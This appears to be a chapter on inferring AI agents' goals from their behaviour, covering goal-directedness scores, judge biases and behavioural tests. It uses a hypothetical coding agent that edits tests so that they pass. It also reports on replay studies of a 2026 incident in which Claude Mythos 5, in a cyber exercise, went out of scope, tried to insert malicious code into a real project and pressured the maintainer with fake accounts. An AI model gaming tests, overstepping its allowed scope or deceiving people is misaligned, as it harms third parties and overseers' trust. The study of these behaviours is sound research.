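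Order also affects language models that judge text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports on four models that compared pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models could not declare a tie, the share of pairs on which they changed their verdict with the order ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

A position bias can also look like a dislike. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which models chose between product descriptions written by people and by language models. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, well below its rate for other models' descriptions. Position decided 72% of the choices that involved its own text, compared with 26% of the others. Among the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders, it chose its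 own text 83% of the time, and the apparent dislike disappeared.

To separate order from preference, *DIAL* (2026) adds an order effect b to the choice model:

P(choose A when A comes first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + b)))

Here s_A and s_B are the values of the two answers to the judge, and b changes sign when B comes first. Suppose a judge chooses A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds of choosing A are 1.39 and −0.41. Half their sum is the difference in value, 0.49, and half their difference is the order effect, 0.90. Without the order effect, the judge would choose A 62% of the time. If A always came first, the analyst could estimate only the sum of the difference in value and the order effect.

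Effects of length and salience are harder to classify as biases. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, fitted a similar model to choices between hotel rooms and calculated how much extra each language model would pay for each feature. Shortening the description of the hotel's club roughly halved the club's implied value. Lengthening the description of the harbour view nearly doubled the view's implied value for Gemini-3.1-Pro and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. But the short version left out the club's breakfast and cocktails, and the long one added sunsets and famous people's boats. Some of the change may therefore be a reasonable response to information rather than a bias towards longer text.

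When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini-3.1-Pro that a company was paying for a comfortable stay, and showed it three earlier choices of the more expensive room, the fitted model implied that Gemini preferred higher prices. They treat this as a failure of the method, since Gemini had probably used price as a sign of comfort, which would make the inferred goal spurious. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that 17 models often responded to ratings, prices and persuasive nudges three to ten times as strongly as people did. A strong response to ratings could reflect a preference for quality, so the size of an effect doesn't show that it is a bias.

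An analyst can also find biases that aren't there. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) describes simulated, unbiased agents that learned by Bayes' rule. The researchers fitted the agents' choices with a standard learning model in which an agent adjusts its estimates by a constant fraction after each result. In the fitted model, the agents seemed to give too much weight to good news and to results that confirmed their choices. This apparent bias arose because a Bayesian learner adjusts its estimates less as evidence accumulates.

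### Is a bias just another preference?

A sceptic can object that the coding agent's habit is simply a preference for edited tests. If an edit is worth 10 to the agent and everything else 0, a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 predicts an edit with probability 0.9999, so this preference explains ten edits as well as a habit does. Because of theoretical limits on inferring goals, past behaviour alone cannot rule out this interpretation.

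Some of these redescriptions fail because goals are about outcomes. A shopping agent gets the same product whichever row lists it, so a preference for the top row is not a goal in this sense. If a reward could depend on anything, every behaviour would be optimal under some reward, and saying that an agent had a goal would not explain its behaviour.

In other cases, the analyst can change something that matters to a preference but not to a habit. In *outcome devaluation*, for example, psychologists make a reward less attractive and see whether the animal still works for it. In the experiment described in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before the test, the researchers let them drink freely, either the flavour they had worked for or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour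 they had worked for, which suggests that they had been pressing to get it. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises earlier experiments in which extensive training made animals insensitive to devaluation.

The analyst can run a similar test on the coding agent by restoring the original test file before every check and telling the agent so. Editing the file then no longer makes the tests pass. Under the proxy goal, a fix is still worth 2, but an edit is now worth 0, the same as a report. At β = 1, an agent with this goal should edit in 11% of sessions, while an agent with the habit should still edit in every session. Five edits in five sessions would favour the habit over the proxy goal by about 73,000 to 1. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) note in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a trained machine can be copied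 exactly. The analyst can therefore give one copy the original task and another the changed one, and compare many runs of each.

An agent that keeps editing after editing has become useless may have a habit, or it may not have understood or believed that editing had become useless. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in research on people. Earlier studies had devalued a food by letting participants eat their fill. Many kept working for it, apparently out of habit, but they might have wanted it for later. When the new study made the outcome cost money instead, most of its 107 participants stopped working for it. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

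If the coding agent wanted to edit tests as an end in itself, as the sceptic can still claim, it should look for tests to edit, ask for access when it has none and give up other rewards for the chance. A habit would produce edits only in the situations that trigger it. If the agent doesn't seek out edits in these ways, positing the preference adds no predictions beyond those of a habit. Similarly, if Beth knew that the noodle shop was closed, her detour is evidence that doughnuts are a temptation to her and not her goal, because someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have gone straight to the doughnut shop.

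## Choosing candidate goals and scoring behaviour against them

Most of the examples so far compare two goals for the coding agent, working software and passing tests, and somebody had to think of both. Bayes' rule only moves probability between the goals on the list, so it cannot show that all of them are wrong. An analyst can avoid this limitation by scoring each goal separately on how much better it predicts the agent's behaviour than random choice does.

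### A score for a single goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. Their score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much it helps. The analyst picks a candidate goal, finds the β at which it best predicts the agent's choices, and subtracts the predictive accuracy of random choice:

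MEG = max over β of the average of [ log P(a | s, goal, β) − log(1/n) ]

Here n is the number of options, and the average is over the choices the agent makes. If an episode contains several decisions, their terms are added.

In the paper's example, a mouse can smell whether cheese is to its left or its right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The model therefore predicts a move towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 80% when β = log 2. At that value, the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice gives log ½ = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite, the average log-probability is 0 and the score is 0.69.

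These scores are average log-likelihood ratios. Ten moves by the first mouse, eight of them towards the cheese, favour cheese-seeking over random movement by 6.9 to 1. Ten moves by the second favour it by 1,024 to 1. The highest possible score is log n per decision, so an agent can score higher in a longer task or one with more options. If the agent's actions have no effect on the goal, the score is zero. Unlike Everitt and colleagues' score, MEG does not account for ability, so a clumsy mouse and a half-hearted one get the same score if they behave alike.

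### Fitting β over several decisions

For a single decision, the model is the ordinary Boltzmann formula. For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues use the maximum-causal-entropy model with its soft Q-values. The analyst starts from the last decision, where the value of an action is just its expected reward, and works backwards:

Q_soft(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + (1/β) · log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s′, a′)) ]

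Suppose the cheese is two squares away, the mouse has exactly two moves, reaching the cheese is worth 1 and β is 2. If the first move is towards the cheese, the second is too with probability 0.88. The first move is towards the cheese with probability only 0.81, because a mouse that is halfway there may still turn back. Among all the ways of behaving that reach the cheese equally often, this is the most random. By varying β, the analyst can cover every level of competence without assuming anything else about the agent.

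To find the best β, the analyst can use a simple rule for the slope of predictive accuracy:

slope = agent's average utility − model's average utility at the current β

β should rise if the agent does better than the model and fall if it does worse. The first mouse averages 0.6 and the model averages 0 at β = 0, so the slope there is 0.6. With a step size of 1, β goes from 0 to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, and settles at log 2, or 0.693. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so this search cannot settle at the wrong value. For the perfect mouse, β rises without limit, but the score still approaches 0.69.

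### Scale and sign

Because the analyst fits β separately for each goal, the scale ambiguity in the utilities does not affect the score. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the perfect mouse's average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, making the mouse seem more strongly directed at the same cheese. It would lower the 80% mouse's average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than random choice.

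The score also stays the same if the analyst multiplies the utilities by a negative number, because MEG allows β to be negative. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time therefore scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, with β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the agent's results are to be an accident. They add that one could put a minus sign on the score when the agent does worse than random choice.

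An analyst looking for wrong goals needs to know the sign of β. Suppose the coding agent edits the test in every session. Editing is the worst option under the intended goal, so at β = −∞ that goal predicts the behaviour perfectly and scores the maximum, log 3 = 1.10. The proxy goal scores only log 1.5 = 0.41, because it cannot predict whether the agent will edit or fix. An analyst who ignored the sign would report that the agent was strongly directed at working software. The negative sign suggests sabotage, but the goal of passing the tests with as little work as possible also scores 1.10. If the analyst allows only non-negative values of β, the intended goal scores 0 and the proxy goal still scores 0.41.

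### A list that leaves out the real goal

Suppose the coding agent fixes the bug in five of ten episodes and edits the test in the other five, and working software is the only goal on the analyst's list. As in the earlier calibration example, the agent does no better on this goal than random choice would, so the fitted β is 0. The score is therefore also 0, and the agent appears to have no goal.

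Now the analyst adds the proxy goal. Each of the ten choices is worth 2 under it, the maximum, so the best β is infinite and the model gives each choice a probability of ½. The probability of the whole record rises from (1/3)¹⁰ under the intended goal to (1/2)¹⁰ under the proxy goal, a factor of about 58. If the proxy goal had a prior probability of 5%, its probability is now 75%. The same record gave a ratio of 660 when β was fixed at 1. The evidence is weaker here because the intended goal is scored with its best-fitting β. The evidence also cannot rule out the habit described earlier, which would produce the same record.

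An observer can also miss a goal because the list of candidate goals does not allow the goal to change. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of how a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the "agent" explanation, the triangle takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, except for a fraction of random moves. In the "device" explanation, it follows a fixed rule based on its last move and what is in front of it. Each explanation has a prior probability of one half.

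In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then changed course and went to the green one. When each agent could have only one goal, the log-likelihood was −92 for the agent explanation and −64 for the device explanation, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal, the log-likelihood of the agent explanation rose to −30, making it the much better fit.

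### A low β as a warning

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using β to detect a missing goal. If the agent's goal is on the candidate list, its behaviour should look fairly purposeful under that goal. So if β is low for every candidate, the real goal may be missing from the list.

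Researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidate goals were 19 weightings of three concerns: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and keeping away from the laptop. For each weighting, it considered nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. When the researchers told people to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weighting. When they told people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the three concerns, the robot spread its probability over all the weightings at the lowest values of β.

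A robot that keeps β fixed gets no such warning. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), a person steers a simulated robot arm towards a goal the robot doesn't know, along a path that passes near one it does. In a test with an ideal path, the robot's probability for a wrong goal quickly went to 1, because that goal fitted less badly than the other one on the list. Meanwhile the fitted β stayed low for both. The researchers calculated it as

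β = (time steps × dimensions of the control input) / (2 × excess cost),

where the excess cost is how much more the person's path costs than the best path for that goal. In a study with 11 people, a robot that gave up control when β was low hindered them less on unfamiliar tasks than one that assumed β = 1. Each person then demonstrated the new tasks five times, and the robot learned the missing goals and added them to its list.

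But β can be high even when the real goal is missing from the list. Bobu and colleagues repeated the task of keeping the cup away from the body from a different starting position. Some people's movements also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred, with a high β, that they cared about the laptop. Only demonstrations that ignored the laptop revealed the error. A longer list of goals is more likely to include one that fits a few demonstrations by accident, so it needs more varied evidence.

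β can also be low when the real goal is on the list. People who were told to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the best path under the robot's definition went straight down and then along the table. A single demonstration looked noisy and did not clearly favour any goal, although all 12 together identified the right one. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very clumsy person pursuing a known goal can look like someone with a new one.

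We therefore cannot tell from a low β which assumption failed. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose. The coding agent's ten episodes gave a β of 0 for the intended goal. The agent may have the proxy goal or the habit, it may believe the tests are faulty, or it may have been unable either to fix five of the bugs or to report failure. Random choice is the least likely explanation, because it would give only a 1.7% chance of never reporting failure in ten episodes.

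A robot can use the warning without knowing its cause. In another study by Bobu and colleagues, 12 people pushed the arm to correct its movements, and the robot learned less from corrections with a low β. This reduced regret when people were correcting something the robot could not represent (p = 0.001), and made no significant difference otherwise. But an analyst investigating an AI system would be wrong to ignore behaviour that fits no listed goal, because it may be the only sign of a hidden goal.

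### Adding candidates

An analyst who suspects that a goal is missing has to think of new candidates. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes an algorithm that generates plausible guesses and then discards those under which the observed actions would be irrational. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), language models add goals to a robot's list during a conversation and remove any that seem unlikely, undesirable or unsafe. This filtering makes sense for a robot deciding how to help somebody, but an analyst who removed unsafe goals would lose the ones most worth checking.

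Each added candidate also raises the chance that some goal fits by accident. In the extreme case, the list includes goals about the agent's own actions, which can make any behaviour optimal. Ten episodes with three options each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of actions, and the goal of producing the observed sequence predicts it perfectly. That goal's total score is 11.0, compared with 4.1 for the proxy goal.

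MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing which variables a goal may depend on and leaving out the agent's actions. For the same reason, they say that scoring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text would not be very informative. Orseau and colleagues average over the candidate goals instead of taking the best one. If all 59,049 sequence goals have equal weight, their average probability for the observed record is 1/59,049, the same as under random choice, so they lose their advantage. The proxy goal is still ahead of random choice by 58 to 1. For unlimited lists, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to goals that take longer to describe. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also considers how sparse a reward function is, meaning how few situations it rewards.

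### A narrower goal than the real one

Even when goals depend only on outcomes, the best-fitting one can be spurious. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row, but wind sometimes blows it upwards. The top right square is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. They calculated the score for the agent's true reward, then used a neural network to search for the reward over positions that scored highest.

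| Agent | Score for true reward | Score for best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal 1 square wide | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal 2 squares wide | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal 3 squares wide | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal 4 squares wide | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Original goal, 10% of moves random | 2.4 | 26.1 |

In the first row, the search found a reward that scored lower than the true one. A neural network search can miss the best answer, so its result is only a lower bound.

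When the goal region is wider, more ways of behaving do well, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. But the optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, as would an agent that wanted only those squares. With a region four squares wide, the gap of 16.5 means an average episode favours the narrower goal over the true one by about 15 million to 1. More episodes of the same kind would make the analyst more certain of the narrower goal. To tell the two goals apart, the analyst would have to start the agent closer to the other goal squares or block the nearest ones.

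In the last row, a small amount of random movement reduces the score for the true reward almost to zero. This is probably because the model assigns the lowest probability to slips where they lose the most reward, whereas the agent slipped as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. The model can only account for these slips with a low β, which makes it worse at predicting the agent's other moves. The reward found by the search avoided this problem and scored more than ten times as high. An analyst who accepted it would have inferred a goal the agent didn't have, because the model was wrong about the agent's noise.

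MEG can also give a high score for something that the agent wants only as a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome. For example, if the coding agent wants its user's approval, and the user checks only whether the tests pass, the agent will score at least as high for passing tests as for approval. The analyst therefore doesn't have to trace effects far into the future, but can't tell from the score whether the agent would still care about the tests if the user started reading the code.

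### Limits of the score

MacDermott and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the choice of variables. In the ten episodes above, an analyst who records only whether the software works can give the agent a score of at most 0.06 per episode, while one who records whether the tests are green can give it 0.41. The researchers therefore describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides, and a low score may only mean that the analyst chose the wrong variables.

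The score also applies only to the situations in which the agent was observed. Two agents that behave almost identically can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from spurious ones, because a true goal should still predict the agent's behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

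To calculate MEG over a series of decisions, the analyst must be able to run different policies in the agent's environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. The calculation may also be infeasible for large problems, and the published experiments used only small grids.

MEG compares a goal only with random choice, so a machine that follows a simple rule can score well for any goal that the rule happens to serve. Orseau and colleagues' device explanation is a stricter baseline. When their triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation had a log-likelihood of −18 and the agent explanation −37. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the agent explanation still fit better, with −72 against −84. A comparison of this kind would help with language models. Everitt and colleagues considered counting how often a model repeated a measurement as a sign of goal-directedness,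 but noted that models can also repeat the same output because they are stuck in a loop.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a more basic objection. They argue that a score like MEG reflects how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or something to eat. Similarly, "green tests" and "green tests whenever someone is checking" get the same score if someone was checking in every episode. The two goals differ in what the agent will do unobserved, so an analyst has a practical reason to list both and look for episodes where nobody was checking. If two descriptions would never lead to different behaviour, the analyst does not need to choose between them.

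Their other main criticism is that the method treats everything except the agent as a passive environment. They imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If the first mouse moves away from it, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first expects the second to do. Game theory can represent such reasoning, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same problem arises if a coding agent adapts to a reviewer who is also adapting to the agent.

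Looking inside a system may not be an easy alternative to inferring its goals from behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The test was limited to raw weights and very simple networks, but it shows that two systems can have the same goal without any obvious resemblance in their weights.

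## Reading failures of AI systems: wrong goal, false belief or error

We could check every inference about the coding agent because we set its goal in the example. Nobody can look up the goal of a real AI system, so the analyst has to work out what behaviour each explanation of a failure predicts and look for cases where the predictions differ. Researchers have done this for several real failures, with mixed success.

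### A model distracted by a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on moving square by square through grids towards a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text, so it did not need to explore, and the researchers could calculate the best moves exactly.

In some grids, a locked door blocked the way. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still reached the goal almost every time, and 97% of its moves were optimal. But it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that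 key in 67.3% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues did not infer a reward from these choices, but we can calculate what a Boltzmann fit would give. If the two paths differ only in the key, the model's odds of 2.06 to 1 for the path with the key imply that the key is worth log 2.06, or 0.72, at β = 1. The 17% figure from the grids without a door fits the same value if a detour lowers the reward by about 2.3 units. An analyst would conclude from both experiments that keys have a small positive reward for the model, and more runs of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

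This could easily be a spurious goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress that association to follow its instructions. The association could act as a false belief that the key will be needed or as a habit of going to keys whatever they do, and a weak preference for keys would produce the same record. The 75% figure also needs a baseline, because about half of all possible moves in an open grid bring the agent nearer to any given square. The model reached the goal slightly less often with a key on one of the paths (71.4%) than without one (75.5%), but chance could easily produce a gap that size in about 100 runs of each kind.

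The researchers ruled out a habit of moving in particular directions. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. A model that simply favoured moving right or down, as some shopping agents favour the top row of a page, would have done worse on some versions than on others.

### Right moves on the wrong map

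The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. To find out whether it was acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small neural network that predicts something from another model's internal activations. Their probe predicted whether each square was a wall, open space, the goal or the model's own position, and was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the goal and the model within two squares of their true positions, but was much worse at locating walls.

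The researchers then calculated the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. These moves may have been competent attempts to reach the goal from where the model believed it was.

If so, an analyst who judges the moves against the real grid will underestimate how strongly the model pursues the goal. Suppose that at each step the model chooses between a right move and a wrong one, which differ in value by one unit. Averaged over the five grid sizes, about 87% of its moves were optimal on the real grid, which gives a β of 1.9. If 58% of the remaining moves were right given what the model believed, its accuracy relative to those beliefs was 94% and its β was 2.8.

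That correction assumes that every move that was optimal on the real grid was also optimal on the model's own map, but some of these moves were not optimal on the decoded maps. Only 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the decoded maps, so overall these maps predict the model's behaviour less well than the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing each blurred map to one position for the goal and one for the model. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but part of that rise is automatic, because with each added position more moves can count as optimal.

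An inaccurate map will also make some mistakes look correct by chance. On an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make many bad moves look good. The decoded map could account for the smallest share of mistakes in mazes (37%), where the model also erred most, on a third of its moves.

The main gap in the evidence is that a probe can find information that the model's later computations never use. To check for this, the researchers tried *activation patching*, which means replacing some of the model's activations with those from a run where the goal or the model was in a different place. If the model relied on the information the probe had found, its moves should have changed. They changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at the part of the text that described the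 grid or immediately before the answer. Patching single layers at the positions where the probe had found its map did not change the moves. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and it is still unclear whether the model acts on the decoded map. False beliefs are a plausible explanation for many of the mistakes, but the evidence for them is so far only correlational.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

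Arghal and colleagues needed access to the model's activations. Hägele and colleagues, whose *Hot Mess* paper came up at the start, need only repeated runs. Their split of a model's error into bias and variance has an exact form:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

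They measured this on science and general-knowledge questions, real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. Their models, all from 2025, also included o3-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. When the models reasoned for longer, variance made up a larger share of their error, but that could be because harder questions take longer. The researchers therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question, and found that the long attempts were more incoherent even though they were about as accurate.

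Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as incoherent or more so, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made them more coherent, but this effect was smaller than the drop in coherence seen when models naturally reasoned for longer.

Hägele and colleagues interpret failures that are mostly bias as misalignment, and failures that are mostly variance as something like industrial accidents. They conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. This agrees with the 2023 theory of Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's senior researchers, that more intelligent entities behave less coherently.

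### Why the split does not identify a goal

The measurements support this reading only if bias indicates a goal and variance indicates the lack of one. The coding agent shows that neither has to be true. We can treat fixing the bug as the correct answer and score each session by squared error, one version of the measure the researchers tried.

| Agent | Behaviour | Share of error due to variance |
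|---|---|---|
| Intended goal, β = 1 | Fixes 67%, reports 24%, edits 9% | 73% |
| Proxy goal, β = 3 | Fixes half, edits half | 50% |
| Wants green tests with the least work | Always tampers, in one of four ways | 38% |
| Intended goal, cannot fix the bug | Always reports failure | 0% |

The honest agent in the last row has the most consistent error of the four, so it is the most clearly misaligned on Hägele and colleagues' reading, even though it does the best it can with the options it has. A missing ability can therefore make an error as consistent as a habit or a false belief can.

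The agent in the third row, by contrast, pursues a wrong goal in every session, but more than a third of its error counts as variance because its method varies. If the analyst recorded all four methods as "tampering", that share would fall to zero. As with near-duplicate options in a choice set, the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the behaviour.

The measure can also rise simply because an agent improves. For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed and compared the result with passing all of them. Take a single test that the agent passes with probability p:

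error = 1 − p, bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p), so variance / error = p

For one test, then, error-incoherence is the pass rate. If an agent goes from passing half the time to passing nine times in ten, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, although it has only become more reliable. Over many tests, the measure is an average of the pass rates, with more weight on the tests that the agent fails more often. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can have a lower error rate and a higher error-incoherence at once, which limits what the measure can show about danger. The comparison of long and short attempts is stronger evidence, because accuracy was similar in both groups.

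Some of the other evidence does not bear on wrong goals. Open-ended safety questions had no single correct answer, so the researchers could measure only how much the meaning of the answers varied. In another experiment, they trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimises a simple function, and found that variance came to dominate the errors as the networks grew. Every network learned from examples of the right objective being pursued, so none had much opportunity to acquire a wrong one. The agent that ignored a moved coin acquired its wrong goal because its training examples fitted two goals equally well, but this experiment had no such ambiguity.

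The paper's results do support the narrower claim that a model whose failures on a task vary a lot from run to run is probably not following one fixed plan that produces the same bad outcome each time. Hägele and colleagues do not claim that bias disappears, and they argue that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important. But a model can be inconsistent between runs and still act purposefully within a run, as happened in an incident from July 2026.

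### An attack on a real target

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

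Inventing several people to support a request takes planning, and everything the model did in that run served the same end. Yet measured by error-incoherence, the failure was mostly an accident. If we score each run as clean or not clean, error-incoherence equals the share of clean runs, which was 79%. That figure does reflect how hard it was to predict which run would go wrong.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it falsely believed they were part of the exercise. A model that would never knowingly attack a stranger might attack someone it took for a character in a game, and an analyst could not tell from the incident alone whether Mythos 5 was such a model or one that gave little weight to harming strangers. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers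 were not yet sure to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with altered information. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from there while another AI system simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

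Even with all 16 statements in place, the attack rate did not fall, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. But when they asked the model about the attack separately, with the same summary, about four statements were enough for it to say more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

This rules out the simple version of the false-belief explanation. If the model had attacked only because nobody had told it that the maintainer was real, telling it should have made a difference. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the statements changed what the model believed while it was acting, and not just what it said when asked. Suppose that a model that cares about strangers attacks in 10% of replays if it believes the target is real and in 90% if it does not, and that a model that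 doesn't care attacks in 90% either way. If the statements certainly changed the model's belief, each attack multiplies the odds that it doesn't care by 9, and 25 attacks are enough to conclude that it doesn't. If there is a 20% chance that the statements failed in every replay, the 25 attacks together multiply the odds by only 5.

There is some evidence for such a failure. In many replays the model went on to say that the maintainer was simulated, and the longer it worked, the more often it said so when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends to reach whatever conclusion would allow it to finish its task. They point to its weak arguments. For example, it often cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI character. Human developers who use such assistants keep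 the same kind of file, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments like this than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic had found the same tendency to disregard or misread evidence of being on the real internet when it investigated other incidents.

All the invalid arguments that the researchers found favoured the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was not a real person. But the maintainer was real, so most arguments for that conclusion were bound to be bad, which weakens the evidence that the model was favouring whatever belief helped with its task. A better test would use a simulated target and a task where believing the target was real would help. If the model then argued badly for that belief, we could be more confident that the task was influencing its reasoning.

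If motivated reasoning is the right description, "false belief" and "wrong goal" are no longer separate explanations, because the goal produces the belief. The earlier rule for inferring goals and beliefs together assumed that beliefs don't depend on goals. An analyst who kept that assumption would attribute each attack to an honest mistake about the target and could miss the disposition behind it.

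### What a ban changed

The researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack to the summary, and Mythos 5 then attacked in three of 25 replays. AISI finds it concerning that the number was not zero, and notes that such limits would normally appear in the user's or developer's instructions rather than a summary. But the fall from 25 to three is just as important for identifying the goal. It weighs against a drive to attack this target for its own sake, and against a habit that persists regardless of instructions. It fits a model that tries to finish its assigned task, obeys most explicit bans, and gives much less weight to harm it has not been told to avoid.

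The model attacked in all 25 replays, so the real attack rate is above 89% with 95% confidence. At β = 1, a fall from that rate to 12% means that the ban lowered the value of attacking, relative to the alternatives, by at least about four units. The statements that the maintainer was real had no visible effect, but 25 replays could not detect a fall in the attack rate from 99.9% to 99%, which would correspond to 2.3 units. The model may have given some weight to avoiding harm to a stranger, but not enough to outweigh finishing the task.

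The replays also start when the model was about to submit the malicious code, a point it reached in only a few runs. They show how hard it was to turn back from there, but give little evidence of how often the model would get there. Another problem is that a model may correctly suspect that the replay isn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason.

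Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. For three of the six, this inconsistency nearly disappeared when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. Any one question may therefore be an unreliable way to find out what a model believes.

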